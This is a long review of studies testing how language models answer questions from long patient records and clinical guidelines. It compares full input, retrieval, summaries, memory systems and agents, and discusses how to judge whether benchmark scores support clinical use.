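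In ClinTraceBench, models abstained more reliably when they saw less of the history. The four models' average abstention rate was 92% when they saw only the last visit and 76% when they saw the full history. Some of this gap arose because software failed to recognise long-winded refusals. When Wang and colleagues counted refusals more leniently, the rates were 93% and 84%. The rest of the gap may exist because a longer history contains more details that look like an answer.

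Wang and colleagues found that roughly half of the genuine errors with the full history were made-up values. Hallucination is therefore rare mainly when the record contains the answer. A hospital that tests a model only on answerable questions could easily conclude that the model almost never makes things up.

However, giving a model less of the patient's history is a poor way to make it safer. Haiku answered 42% of all ClinTraceBench questions correctly when given only the last visit, compared with 71% when given the full dialogue. The effect on abstention also varied by model in Akinrele and colleagues' experiment. Llama 3.2 3B and GLM-4 9B abstained more often when given only recent conversations than when given the full history, but Qwen3 8B abstained less often.

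Synthetic Hospital tests abstention differently, by asking for a summary for a particular specialist, such as a cardiologist, when nothing in the record is relevant to that specialty. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly declined 71% of the time, GPT 5.3 40% and Llama 4 Scout 16%. GPT 5.3 ranked first overall in the paper's main results, so a high average score does not mean that a model reliably abstains when it should.

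### Giving the model selected passages

Cahoon and colleagues also compared retrieval with giving the model recent notes. For retrieval, they cut the notes into 4,000-character passages and gave the model the 50 that best matched the question, about 50,000 tokens in all.

Searching records by meaning matched or beat giving models the most recent notes on fact recall, while using 69% fewer tokens on average. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gained the most, with recall rising by 0.18, compared with 0.06 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.03 for GPT 5.4 Nano. Searching for shared words was less reliable. It raised Flash Lite's recall by 0.07 but lowered Nano's by the same amount. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, the 50-passage limit would save about $1.65 per question.

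Retrieval also helped in some cases where the evidence was already in the recent notes. One question was about the latest bone marrow biopsy of a patient with myelofibrosis, a bone marrow cancer. Claude Opus 4.7 contradicted itself about whether the biopsy existed when it was given the recent notes, which Cahoon and colleagues attribute to repeated text and unclear dates. With selected passages instead, it found the biopsy report, which described normal bone marrow function and so made a relapse seem less likely.

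Retrieval did not solve the problem of connecting information across visits. With a search by meaning, average recall was 0.13 lower on cross-encounter questions than on single-event questions, about the same drop as with recent notes. A search can return five passages that all mention one admission and miss the passage about another admission that the question also depends on.

Akinrele and colleagues also report that, in MedLoCoMo, retrieval worked better than giving a model the full history. They tested retrieval of passages from the conversations, short facts that a model had extracted from them, and a mixture of the two. On answerable questions, the average score was 63% with the mixture and 45% with the full history.

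Most of that gap comes from Mistral 7B, which gave a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it received the full history. The study counted the rest as wrong. Without Mistral, the averages are 62% and 57%. Qwen3 8B had a 32,000-token window, too small for a typical MedLoCoMo history. For Llama and GLM-4, whose windows could hold most of the histories, the mixture was only about 2 points better. Matching the full history with a small fraction of the text is still useful, but the experiment is weak evidence that extra history confuses a model whose window can hold it.

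### Summaries and memory systems

A hospital could also process each record once and reuse the result. A model might write a summary, or software could put the facts from each visit in a table. A memory system such as Mem0 extracts short facts, stores them, and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to each question.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods in ClinTraceBench. The table shows the percentage of questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right:

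| What the model received | One laboratory value | Change over visits | Treatments | Unanswerable | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 84 | 47 | 95 | 75 | 70 |
| Five best-matching visits | 79 | 43 | 93 | 79 | 66 |
| Table of each visit | 92 | 41 | 69 | 44 | 60 |
| Facts from Mem0 | 49 | 39 | 66 | 73 | 52 |
| 500-token summary | 36 | 34 | 45 | 74 | 46 |
| Last visit only | 12 | 35 | 37 | 93 | 45 |
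| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

All four models scored highest overall with the full dialogue. The summary barely helped with questions about changes over time, because 500 tokens cannot hold every value from every visit. Doubling its length did not fix this. The table was best for looking up a single value, but a model using it answered more than half of the unanswerable questions.

Summaries and memory systems can also keep two facts but lose the connection between them. Wang and colleagues added to some dialogues a sentence in which a doctor linked a finding to a diagnosis, then had software build the summary or memory. When they asked about 19 of these links, models using either of two memory systems recognised at most one, and models using the summary recognised none, although the laboratory result had usually been kept. For the woman with *H. pylori*, a memory system might store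 "took metronidazole in 2026" and "had a tooth infection in 2026" but lose the fact that the metronidazole was for the infection.

The MedLoCoMo results are more favourable to memory systems. Gemma 3 27B answered 34% of the answerable questions correctly with the full history and 43% with Mem0. But it reached 41% with a simple word search, so Mem0's main advantage over it was in abstention. Gemma abstained on about 88% of unanswerable questions with Mem0, compared with 52% with the word search.

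A memory system also has to replace facts that are no longer true. *MedCache* (2026) introduces LEMMA-Bench, which tests this on 91 patients with 1,152 admissions. Their histories include repeated measurements and outdated observations, so the benchmark may help a hospital choose such a system.

### Letting the model search for itself

Agents, which are models that decide what to look up next after reading each result, did worse than simpler methods in BRIE. Recall was 0.08 lower for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.04 lower for Claude Haiku 4.5 when they worked as agents than when they were given recent notes. The agents' scores fell most on cross-encounter questions, by 0.20.

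The agent's design may explain much of this. It could search only by keyword, which misses other names for the same drug, and the search results showed only the first 100 characters of each note. Opus could take up to 300 turns but stopped after about four on average, perhaps because it did not detect that anything was missing. Cahoon and colleagues recommend testing agents with better search tools in future work.

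Park and colleagues tested agents in Synthetic Hospital with 100 patients, 13 tools and a limit of 40 actions. They compared a model that gave a single reply based on the relevant parts of the record, an agent that received the same text, and an agent that had to find the evidence itself.

| Task and model | Single reply | Agent with the text | Agent that searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT 5.3 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
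| Diagnosis, Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Diagnosis, Llama 4 Scout | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Summary, GPT 5.3 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Summary, Mistral Large | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Summary, Llama 4 Scout | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Searching helped all three models list a patient's diagnoses, but agents wrote worse summaries even when they started with the text they needed. Working in many steps seems to have caused most of that decline. Some sessions ended without a usable answer and scored zero. These had accumulated an average of 145,000 input tokens, compared with 60,000 for successful sessions. *AgentEHR* (2026) also describes repeated searches filling the context window with redundant text.

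Part of the gain in diagnosis may come from the way Synthetic Hospital builds its records. Each later note lists the correct diagnoses from earlier visits, so an agent that finds the last note can copy most of the answer. This could explain why Llama 4 Scout had the lowest score of the three when it gave a single reply and the highest when it searched. Real problem lists are often incomplete or out of date, so the same agent might gain less from them.

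Hospitals may also want agents to do more than answer questions. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests whether agents can complete longer tasks in a real record system, including actions such as placing orders, and then checks what changed in the record.

### Why different tests favour different methods

Full input worked best in ClinTraceBench, retrieval did at least as well in BRIE, and agents were both better and worse in Synthetic Hospital. These results differ partly because the records had very different lengths. Giving Claude Haiku 4.5 the full dialogue for all 6,271 ClinTraceBench questions cost $25.76, or 0.4 cents each. At the model's list price of $1 per million input tokens, that suggests the dialogues averaged roughly 4,000 tokens. A model can easily read that much, so leaving anything out mostly risks losing the answer.

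BRIE's recent-notes input averaged more than 300,000 tokens, much of it repeated, and still left out the oldest notes in some records. Retrieval could therefore remove clutter and reach notes the model would otherwise have missed. MedLoCoMo's histories are in between, at about 75,000 tokens. Retrieval was slightly better there for the two small models that could fit most histories in their windows. The tests also used different models and questions, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

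Performance also depends on the type of question. Search works well for finding one biopsy result, but describing a trend requires every value, and a summary requires facts from the whole record. Listing diagnoses is easier for an agent because each diagnosis it finds suggests what to look for next. Xu and colleagues found a similar split in LongMedBench, where retrieval and memory systems helped models find facts, but performance on clinical decisions depended mostly on the information in the model's immediate context.

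BRIE is the most relevant of these comparisons for a hospital with records like Stanford's because it used real notes. Its results support trying a search by meaning first, especially with a cheaper model. The hospital should still separately test questions that span several encounters, since no method handled them as well as questions about a single event.

### How models compare with physicians

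Synthetic Hospital is the only one of the four tests in the table with published scores for physicians doing the same tasks. The best model, Kimi 2.5, scored 0.73 out of 1 at listing a patient's diagnoses. Seven physicians averaged 0.66, with individual scores from 0.21 to 0.89.

Kimi's score does not show that it is better than an average physician, because the physicians saw only 13 patients and the models' scores cover 200. Park and colleagues describe the best model as level with the physicians' average on a matched subset, and well below the best physician. The physicians' scores also varied so widely that their average is a weak standard. A hospital would want to know whether the physician who scored 0.21 made serious mistakes or listed diagnoses in a way that the scoring did not recognise.

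Whether physicians or models do better also depends on the task. When asked to pick out the five most relevant passages in a record, physicians chose relevant ones 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the best model, GPT 5.3. When asked to work out why a colleague had ordered a scan, physicians averaged 0.28 and GPT 5.3 scored 0.52. Answers score higher on that task when they name the same medical concepts as the reference answer, so physicians may have lost points for writing briefly, as they probably did in their summaries.

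## Where models fail on long guidelines

Suppose a doctor in Glasgow asks a model what the woman with *H. pylori* should take next. The model might answer from whatever guidelines were in its training data. It might search a library of guidelines and open the wrong one. Or the doctor might supply the Scottish guideline, so that the model only has to apply it.

Models do not reliably recall guidance. They usually choose the right document if the diagnosis is known, and they apply it fairly well once they have it. But even a strong recent model made twice as many mistakes when given a whole document as when given only the relevant part.

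### Remembering guidance

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (March 2026) introduces CPGBench, the largest test of models' recall of medical guidelines. The benchmark covers 32,155 recommendations, extracted by software from 3,418 guidelines published since 2015. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it.

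The benchmark uses each conversation twice. In the detection task, the model reads the conversation, identifies the recommendation and names the guideline it came from. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. A model judge then checks whether that reply is consistent with the guideline. These are the results for five of the eight models:

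| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

The recommendation appears in the conversation, so a model can recognise it just by reading, though the paper treats recognition as a sign that the model knows the guideline. Llama 3 8B recognised as many recommendations as GPT-5 but followed only about a third as many.

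The last column is a better measure of memory, because the model has to produce the advice itself. It may still be too harsh, since a reply that first asks another sensible question, or gives sound advice from a different country's guideline, could count as a failure. The judge was also sometimes too lenient. In one case the guideline recommended a particular cancer drug, tebentafusp, and GPT-4o passed by mentioning immunotherapy in general.

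Models did slightly worse on 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5 followed 61.3% of these and Llama 3 8B followed 16.7%. All eight models date from April 2024 to August 2025, so current models may recall more.

Testing a model on guidelines published after its release doesn't fully prevent it from answering from memory. GPT-4o followed some recommendations published after its release, and in a manual check of 20 cases, some of these recommendations repeated older advice, such as annual flu vaccination for everyone over six months old.

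CPGBench never gives a model a guideline to read, so its scores say nothing about how models handle long documents.

### How Google turned reference documents into patients

The Google study *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026) tested models with and without the documents. It used 436 monographs from BMJ Best Practice, an online reference for clinicians. Each monograph is a digest of guidelines and other evidence on one condition, not a guideline itself. The set had 354 American editions and 82 international editions of the same topics.

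Gemini 3 Flash first converted the treatment section of each monograph into a decision tree. The branches depend on facts about the patient, such as how severe the illness is or which treatments have failed, and every path ends in a treatment. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, an unstable patient gets an electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm, while a stable outpatient gets drugs to control the heart rate and prevent clots. A tree for *H. pylori* might have a path for patients whose first course failed and who have already taken metronidazole. Gemini also listed each monograph's diagnostic tests, complications, and conditions that can look similar.

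Next, Gemini generated scenarios for two to four patients for each path or list item. For a treatment question, the patient's details had to lead to only one path, and the treatment at the end of that path was the basis for the reference answer. Software and further model checks compared each scenario with the monograph, and Gemini rewrote faulty ones up to five times. This produced 32,621 scenarios. The main test has 3,200 of them, divided equally among diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications.

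Models answered in free text, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded each answer on a four-point scale:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Matches the recommendation or is an acceptable alternative | An equivalent drug from the same class |
| 3 | Safe but not ideal | Leaving out routine monitoring |
| 2 | A significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | Leaving out the first-choice treatment |
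| 1 | Dangerous | An unsafe dose or a missed emergency |

Only a score of 4 counts as following the guidance. Building scenarios this way covers unusual branches that a doctor writing questions by hand might miss. But BMJ's licence prevents Google from releasing the scenarios, so outsiders cannot check them or run the same test.

### Applying the right document

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven Gemini models, all from the smaller Flash and Flash Lite ranges. The table shows the percentage of answers from three of them that scored 4:

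| What the model received | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario alone | 71.6 | 74.8 | 83.1 |
| Web search results | 71.9 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| Up to five monographs that the model chose | 73.2 | 82.1 | 88.9 |
| The right monograph in full | 77.5 | 87.0 | 92.4 |
| The relevant excerpt | 86.1 | 93.0 | 96.2 |

Every model did better with the right monograph than without it, and better still with an excerpt from it, the decision tree or list for that type of question. Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers fell short 16.9% of the time without the monograph, 7.6% with the full monograph and 3.8% with the excerpt. For every model and every kind of input, less than 1% of answers were dangerous.

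One scenario involved a patient with back pain, a weak foot and a reduced ankle reflex. The monograph calls for an immediate MRI scan when there are such signs of nerve damage. With the excerpt, Gemini 3.8 Flash ordered the scan in most runs. With the full monograph, it usually postponed or declined the scan, because it applied a rule meant for uncomplicated back pain that has lasted less than six weeks.

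Something similar happened with a patient whose joint pain, possibly from Lyme disease, had lasted more than four weeks. At that stage, the monograph restricts the confirmatory blood test to one type of antibody, IgG. Gemini followed this rule when given the excerpt, but ordered tests for two types of antibody when given the full monograph.

### Whether length is to blame

Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute the gap between excerpts and full monographs to competing branches, since a full monograph contains advice for many kinds of patients. This explanation is plausible and fits the back pain case well, but the comparison doesn't isolate length, because the excerpt differs from the monograph in other ways.

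The excerpt has a different format because Gemini had already sorted the prose into branches and lists. This may make the right advice easier to find even without shortening the text.

More importantly, the excerpts come from the same extraction that Gemini used to write the scenarios and reference answers. If the extraction listed a particular scan for a condition, the reference answer may well include that scan, and a model given the excerpt has text close to the reference answer. Some of the excerpts' advantage may therefore come from how the test was made.

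The types of mistakes give some indication of how much each explanation matters. Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted its own failures into four groups, shown here as percentages of all answers:

| Mistake | With the excerpt | With the full monograph |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a first-choice treatment or main test | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Postponed something urgent | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Applied the wrong rule or threshold | 0.8 | 2.0 |
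| Left out a secondary check | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Missed secondary checks, such as a scan for a possible underlying tumour, account for about 42% of the difference between the two columns. A model is more likely to include these checks if it is working from the list behind the answer key. Wrong rules and thresholds account for another 31%, and competing branches explain those more naturally. Both effects are probably real, but the percentages are only a rough guide because no clinician checked how Gemini sorted the mistakes.

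The excerpt did not always help. One patient had Crohn's disease with an infected channel near the anus. Given only the section on tests, the model ordered every scan the reference answer required but missed the antibiotics, which were in the treatment section. With the full monograph, it prescribed the antibiotics.

The paper doesn't report how long the monographs are or compare results for long and short ones. They are unlikely to strain the models' capacity, since even a monograph as long as the average NICE guideline would be only about 16,000 tokens at the rate found in Wisconsin's notes. If extra text is the problem, the cause is probably its content rather than the models' capacity.

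A better experiment would start with the relevant section in its original words. As with patient records, one version would add the rest of the monograph and another would add text about unrelated conditions. Testing models on both the original section and Gemini's excerpt would also show how much the excerpt benefits from its format and its link to the answer key.

Newer models lose fewer points when they get the full monograph instead of the excerpt. The gap was 8.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.8 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the ratio of failures has not shrunk, since the older model failed 1.6 times as often with the full monograph as with the excerpt, and the newer one failed twice as often.

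### Gemini as author, candidate and examiner

Google's models wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers, which could have inflated the scores. The main evidence against inflation is a comparison of the grader's scores with physicians' ratings of 200 plans. The grader matched the physician's score exactly on 178 plans (89%) and was within one point on 192 (96%).

Bergamaschi and colleagues measured this agreement on the same 200 plans they used to adjust the grader's instructions, so it is not an independent test of the grader. The physicians also saw an earlier version of the grader's rating before giving their own, which may have influenced them.

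The physicians gave full marks to 158 of the 200 plans, so a grader that gave every plan full marks would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa works out at about 0.67. The grader gave full marks to 13 of the 42 plans that the physicians marked down. Only one plan was dangerous, which is too few to show whether the grader reliably catches dangerous advice.

These errors partly cancel out in the average, since the grader also marked down eight plans that the physicians had passed. It passed 81.5% of the plans, compared with the physicians' 79%. That difference wouldn't change the conclusion that documents help, but it is larger than the gap between some of the models.

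All 200 plans came from one system based on Gemini 3 Flash, so the comparison can't show whether Gemini 3.8 Flash grades its own answers more generously than those of older models, or how it would grade answers from another company's model. The effect of adding a document is more trustworthy than the ranking of models, because the same model answers with and without the document and any favouritism should be similar for both answers. The best check would be to have another company's model grade the answers again and have specialists review a sample of the scenarios, which nobody outside the author group has been able to do.

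### Choosing the right document

In practice, a doctor may not know which document to supply. Bergamaschi and colleagues therefore gave models the titles of all 354 American monographs and let them open at most five. Gemini 3.8 Flash selected the monograph on which the scenario was based in 97.3% of cases about treatment, 88.8% of cases about tests, 88.0% of cases about complications, and 56.1% of cases about diagnosis.

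The difference makes sense because most of the titles are names of conditions. If the woman's record lists *H. pylori*, the title is easy to pick. If it lists only stomach pain, a dozen titles might be relevant, and the model has to make a tentative diagnosis before choosing.

The 56.1% figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The document counted as correct is the one Gemini used to build the scenario, but in some diagnostic scenarios the patient has a different condition from the one in that monograph's title. For example, a scenario built from a monograph on stomach ulcers might describe someone who has gallstones. A model that opened the gallstones monograph would have made a sensible choice, but it would be scored as a miss.

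Finding the document also matters less for diagnosis. Unaided models were much better at diagnostic questions than at choosing tests or treatments, where they more often left out a step that applied to the particular patient.

Letting Gemini 3.8 Flash open more monographs had limited benefits. When it could open only one, 87.0% of its answers scored 4, and raising the limit above three brought little improvement. A higher limit made the selection more likely to include the right monograph, but it also added more monographs about other conditions.

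### Outdated and foreign editions

A model can also open the wrong edition of a document on the right topic. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared American monographs from December 2025 with those from September 2026 and found important changes in 140 topics. They then built 630 scenarios in which the old and new advice would lead to different decisions.

One scenario involves a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The risk threshold for starting medication was 10% in the older edition of the guideline and is 7.5% in the newer one. The correct answer is now to start medication, but a model relying on the older edition would recommend only lifestyle changes.

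Without any document, the seven models followed the new advice 70.9% of the time on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 points and the updated monograph by 15.0 points. Every model did worse with the outdated monograph than with no document.

The regional scenarios produced the same pattern. In one, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a low risk of heart disease. The American edition recommends a statin, while the international edition, following NICE, does not routinely recommend one. There are 731 such pairs, and the prompt always names the patient's country.

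Without a document, models scored 11.1 points lower on the international versions than on the American ones. Some used British terms, such as the 999 emergency number, but still applied American criteria. Giving models the correct edition raised the average international score by 18.9 points, to 77.0%. Giving them the wrong edition again lowered scores below those with no document.

These drops are partly good news, because they show that the models used the text they were given. A model that ignored the outdated edition and answered from memory might have scored higher here, but it would be useless to a doctor who wants to know what a local guideline recommends. The results are more worrying for whoever maintains a hospital's guideline library. If the Glasgow doctor's system contains only the American *H. pylori* advice, the model may do worse than with an empty library.

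Ideally, a model would point out when a document is for another country or may be out of date. The score here depends only on the final recommendation, so it is worth testing separately whether models do this.

### Finding the right passage

Many guideline tools retrieve short passages instead of whole documents. Lewis and colleagues' search of NICE guidelines found passages with high accuracy, but a model had written each query from the passage the query was meant to find. Such queries tend to share the passage's wording and ask about one thing at a time, so they are easier to match than a busy doctor's question.

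Searches of German guidelines have been less successful. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) used two guidelines on strokes and narrowed neck arteries. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) used a 156-page guideline on oral cancer.

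| Study | Who wrote the search questions | Right passage in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | A model, from the passages | 98.2% |
| Vollmer and colleagues | Clinicians and a medical informatician | 92% |
| Vach and colleagues | A model, from the passages | 74.7% |

The best search method also varied between sets of guidelines. Searching by meaning was clearly better than searching for shared words on the NICE guidelines, but on the stroke and artery guidelines, a word search found the right passage 82.0% of the time, more than any of the four meaning-based searches. A hospital should therefore compare search methods on its own guidelines and in its own language.

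Models give wrong answers when they are missing relevant passages. Vach and colleagues asked four models from 2024 a separate set of 85 questions written by specialists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, answering 70.6% correctly and 10.6% wrongly. GPT-4o mini got 57.6% right with retrieval and 20.0% without it.

The four models gave 50 wrong answers when using retrieval. One of the researchers traced 40 to the search, 8 to the model's reasoning and 2 to unclear questions. Sometimes the search returned passages about the wrong procedure, and sometimes the answer was spread over several places or was in a table that the software had made unreadable. Damaged tables would be a serious problem for the NICE urinary guideline, which has separate antibiotic tables.

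Layout can also mislead a model judge. Lewis and colleagues describe a thyroid guideline in which a sentence about an extra blood test applies to both adults and children. Because of the indentation, the judge read the sentence as applying only to children and marked a correct answer about adults as unsupported.

### What retrieval improves

Vollmer and colleagues asked five models the same 50 questions with and without passages from the oral cancer guideline. With the passages, the share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%, according to a model judge, Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The gain was largest for Mistral Small 3.2 (0.94 points) and smallest for GPT-5 (0.30 points), which had less room to improve.

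The drop in hallucinations is large enough to be convincing, but the 42% figure is uncertain. In an earlier round, human experts flagged only 1.3% of Mistral's unaided answers as containing hallucinations, whereas the judge later flagged 36%. The experts' ratings are not a reliable check on the effect of retrieval either, because the experts were not supposed to know which answers had used the guideline but guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, even after software had removed the citations.

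In a further experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 received the correct section directly, so it didn't have to search for it. It made almost no mistakes, with an average accuracy of 4.96 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with retrieved passages and 4.08 from memory. The experiment covered only one model and 50 questions, nearly half of which asked for a specific fact.

Retrieval does not prevent omissions. Seven clinicians rated answers to Lewis and colleagues' 70 questions about NICE guidelines. On average, each clinician judged one of GPT-4.1's answers and three of o4-mini's to be unsafe, mostly because they left out key details, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening. The automatic measure that gave o4-mini 99.5% checks only whether the guideline supports what the answer contains, so an answer that listed only half of the criteria could get full marks.

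None of these three studies compared retrieval with giving the model the whole guideline. Current models could probably process all 156 pages of the oral cancer guideline at once, so the comparison would be easy to add. It would show whether accuracy suffers more from the passages that retrieval misses or from the irrelevant text in the full guideline.

### Matching a guideline to a long record

The woman's doctor needs a model that can read her record and the guideline together. *CliCARE*, by Li, Liang and colleagues, describes a system that attempts this for cancer patients, whose records can exceed 20,000 tokens.

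CliCARE first shortens the record. It keeps the latest note, selects the most informative sentences from older ones, and turns the result into a dated sequence of events, such as diagnoses, scans and treatments. It also converts guidelines into paths, each of which is a recommended sequence of steps. Then it looks for the path that best fits the patient:

match score = the sum, over all steps in the path, of each step's similarity to the most similar event in the record

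A language model reorders the best-scoring paths by clinical plausibility. A model then summarizes the patient's history and recommends what to do next, using the chosen path as a guide.

The researchers tested CliCARE on a private set of Chinese cancer records and on MIMIC-IV. They report that it outperformed both models given the long record and other retrieval methods. A model judge scored the outputs, and its ratings correlated strongly with oncologists' ratings.

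The match score adds up the similarity of each step, so a longer path can score higher even if each step fits less well. A three-step path with similarities of 0.9 would score 2.7, while a five-step path with similarities of 0.7 would score 3.5. The score also does not account for the order of events or the reasons for them.

For the woman with *H. pylori*, the metronidazole prescribed by the dentist would closely resemble the guideline step "treat with metronidazole". The system could then match her to the path for patients in whom two courses have failed. The language model might catch the mistake when it reviews the paths, but only if her shortened record still included the reason for the prescription.

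## Deciding whether a test result supports clinical use

A hospital choosing a language model to assist its doctors will usually have a benchmark score for the model and a list of jobs the doctors want it to do. The score may support using the model for some of those jobs but not others. A model that reliably finds a biopsy report could still write poor discharge summaries, and a model that passes medical exams could be bad at both tasks.

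### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or depression. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, apply it to language models, whose "medical knowledge" is just as hard to observe. They describe several kinds of evidence, and a hospital could look for each of them in BRIE:

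- **Criterion validity** means that scores predict results in real work. Do models with higher fact recall on BRIE leave out less when the hospital's own doctors use them?
- **Content validity** means that the test covers the work. BRIE's questions are ones a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. At Duke, Yeh and colleagues found that 40.4% of tasks asked for a summary or synthesis, 15.9% asked for one or a few facts, and 15.7% asked Scout to draft or rewrite something.
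- **Construct validity** in the narrower sense means that better models score higher. Do models rank in the same order on BRIE as on other measures of the same skill?

Alaa and colleagues checked MedQA, a popular set of American licensing exam questions, against one medical centre's records. For each question, they looked for ten progress notes in which the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. They then compared seven models' accuracy on the exam questions with their accuracy on the matching patients. These are the results for four of the models:

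| Model | Exam questions | Matching patients | Matching patients, if the exam answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama (medical) | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |

A correct exam answer from GPT-4 was almost no help in predicting whether it would be right about a similar patient. Across all seven models, exam accuracy and accuracy on patients were essentially uncorrelated. A hospital that chose the model with the best exam score would have missed the one that did best on its patients.

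Part of the drop probably comes from the format, because the exam questions had answer options and the patient notes did not. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes. Matching cases by the correct answer is crude, since two patients can take the same drug for different reasons. The models are old, and seven are too few to draw a firm conclusion about rankings. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to check an exam score against real records before relying on it.

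Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. Of these, 21 test knowledge, 15 test clinical practice, and 3 test both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests but 45% to 69% on tests of clinical practice, such as simulated conversations with patients. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are a misleading measure of clinical readiness and that models should not work without human oversight.

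The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the benchmarks used different questions and scoring methods. The researchers therefore could not pool the results, and scoring 60% on a hard test may take more skill than scoring 90% on an easy one. Gong and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when models had to work through a conversation. The review covers work up to August 2025, so current models would probably score higher on many of these tests.

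### The cost of checking for omissions

Like BRIE's reviewers, doctors who use an assistant will find a missing fact harder to notice than a wrong one. Scout links every claim to its source, but those links don't show what an answer leaves out. If an answer about the woman with *H. pylori* left out her dental metronidazole, the doctor would have to do the record search that the assistant was supposed to save in order to notice.

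Omissions add up quickly when a summary needs several facts. As a rough example, suppose it needs ten and the model includes each with a probability of 0.78, the best average recall on BRIE with recent notes. If each fact is included independently of the others, the chance that all ten appear is 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%. For a 90% chance of including all ten, the model would have to include each fact about 99% of the time.

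Facts in a record are not independent. A model that finds the right clinic letter will probably report several facts from it, while a model that overlooks the letter will miss them all. If the ten facts came in five pairs, and both facts in a pair were always reported or missed together, the chance of a complete summary would be 0.78⁵, or 29%. If all ten were always reported or missed together, it would be 78%. The average number of missing facts is 2.2 in each case, so clustering increases the number of complete summaries but also produces some very bad ones.

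The facts also differ in importance. If only three of the ten could change the patient's treatment, a model would have a 47% chance of including all three, again assuming independence. Models may include important facts more often than this, since doctors tend to repeat them in later notes. But the woman's metronidazole is important and appears in only one phone note.

Doctors working without an assistant also leave things out. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, 20 clinical staff from seven specialties each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record system alone. The tasks included preparing patient information for a meeting of cancer specialists. The typical time per case, including any checking, was 9.7 minutes without Scout and 6.0 minutes with it. Senior physicians who knew the patients scored the work without knowing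 whether Scout had been used. Work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher out of 10 for completeness and about the same for accuracy and relevance.

The trial is good evidence that checking Scout's output does not always cancel out the time saved. Searching the whole record for omissions would presumably have saved no time, so most participants probably checked less than the whole record, and they still produced more complete work than they did without Scout. But each specialty had only two to six participants, and one physician scored each set of cases, so the trial cannot show how often Scout causes a serious omission. The researchers also came from the health system that built Scout.

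### Assistants already in use

Stanford's ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatEHR's first three months of general use. Software broke 719 summaries into claims and compared each with the patient's record. The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, which are statements that contradict the record. Half of the summaries had at most one error of either kind. During the earlier pilot, common mistakes involved the order of events, laboratory values, and who had done what.

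These rates may be too high. Duke used a similar method on Scout's answers, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and people then checked five of the answers. The judge had flagged 17 of 187 claims as unsupported, but the record supported 11 of the 17. If the same share of the errors flagged by ChatEHR's software were false alarms, the true average would be about 0.8 errors per summary instead of 2.3. Stanford's method may well have been more accurate than Duke's, so this is only an illustration.

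A more serious limitation is that this method checks only the claims in a summary, so it cannot find omissions. User feedback is unlikely to reveal many of them either. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rated its answers, and a doctor who does not know a fact is missing has no reason to report it.

Stanford looked for omissions directly in a separate pilot of MedAgentBrief, which drafts summaries of hospital stays. Physicians could use or ignore the drafts, and they reported any mistakes they found (Stanford University, 2026). According to epocrates, the tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the pilot lasted ten weeks on a unit with 11 physicians. Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports that, of 100 summaries, 25% had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had hallucinations. Physicians judged that most of the unedited summaries had no potential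 for harm and reported no severe harm.

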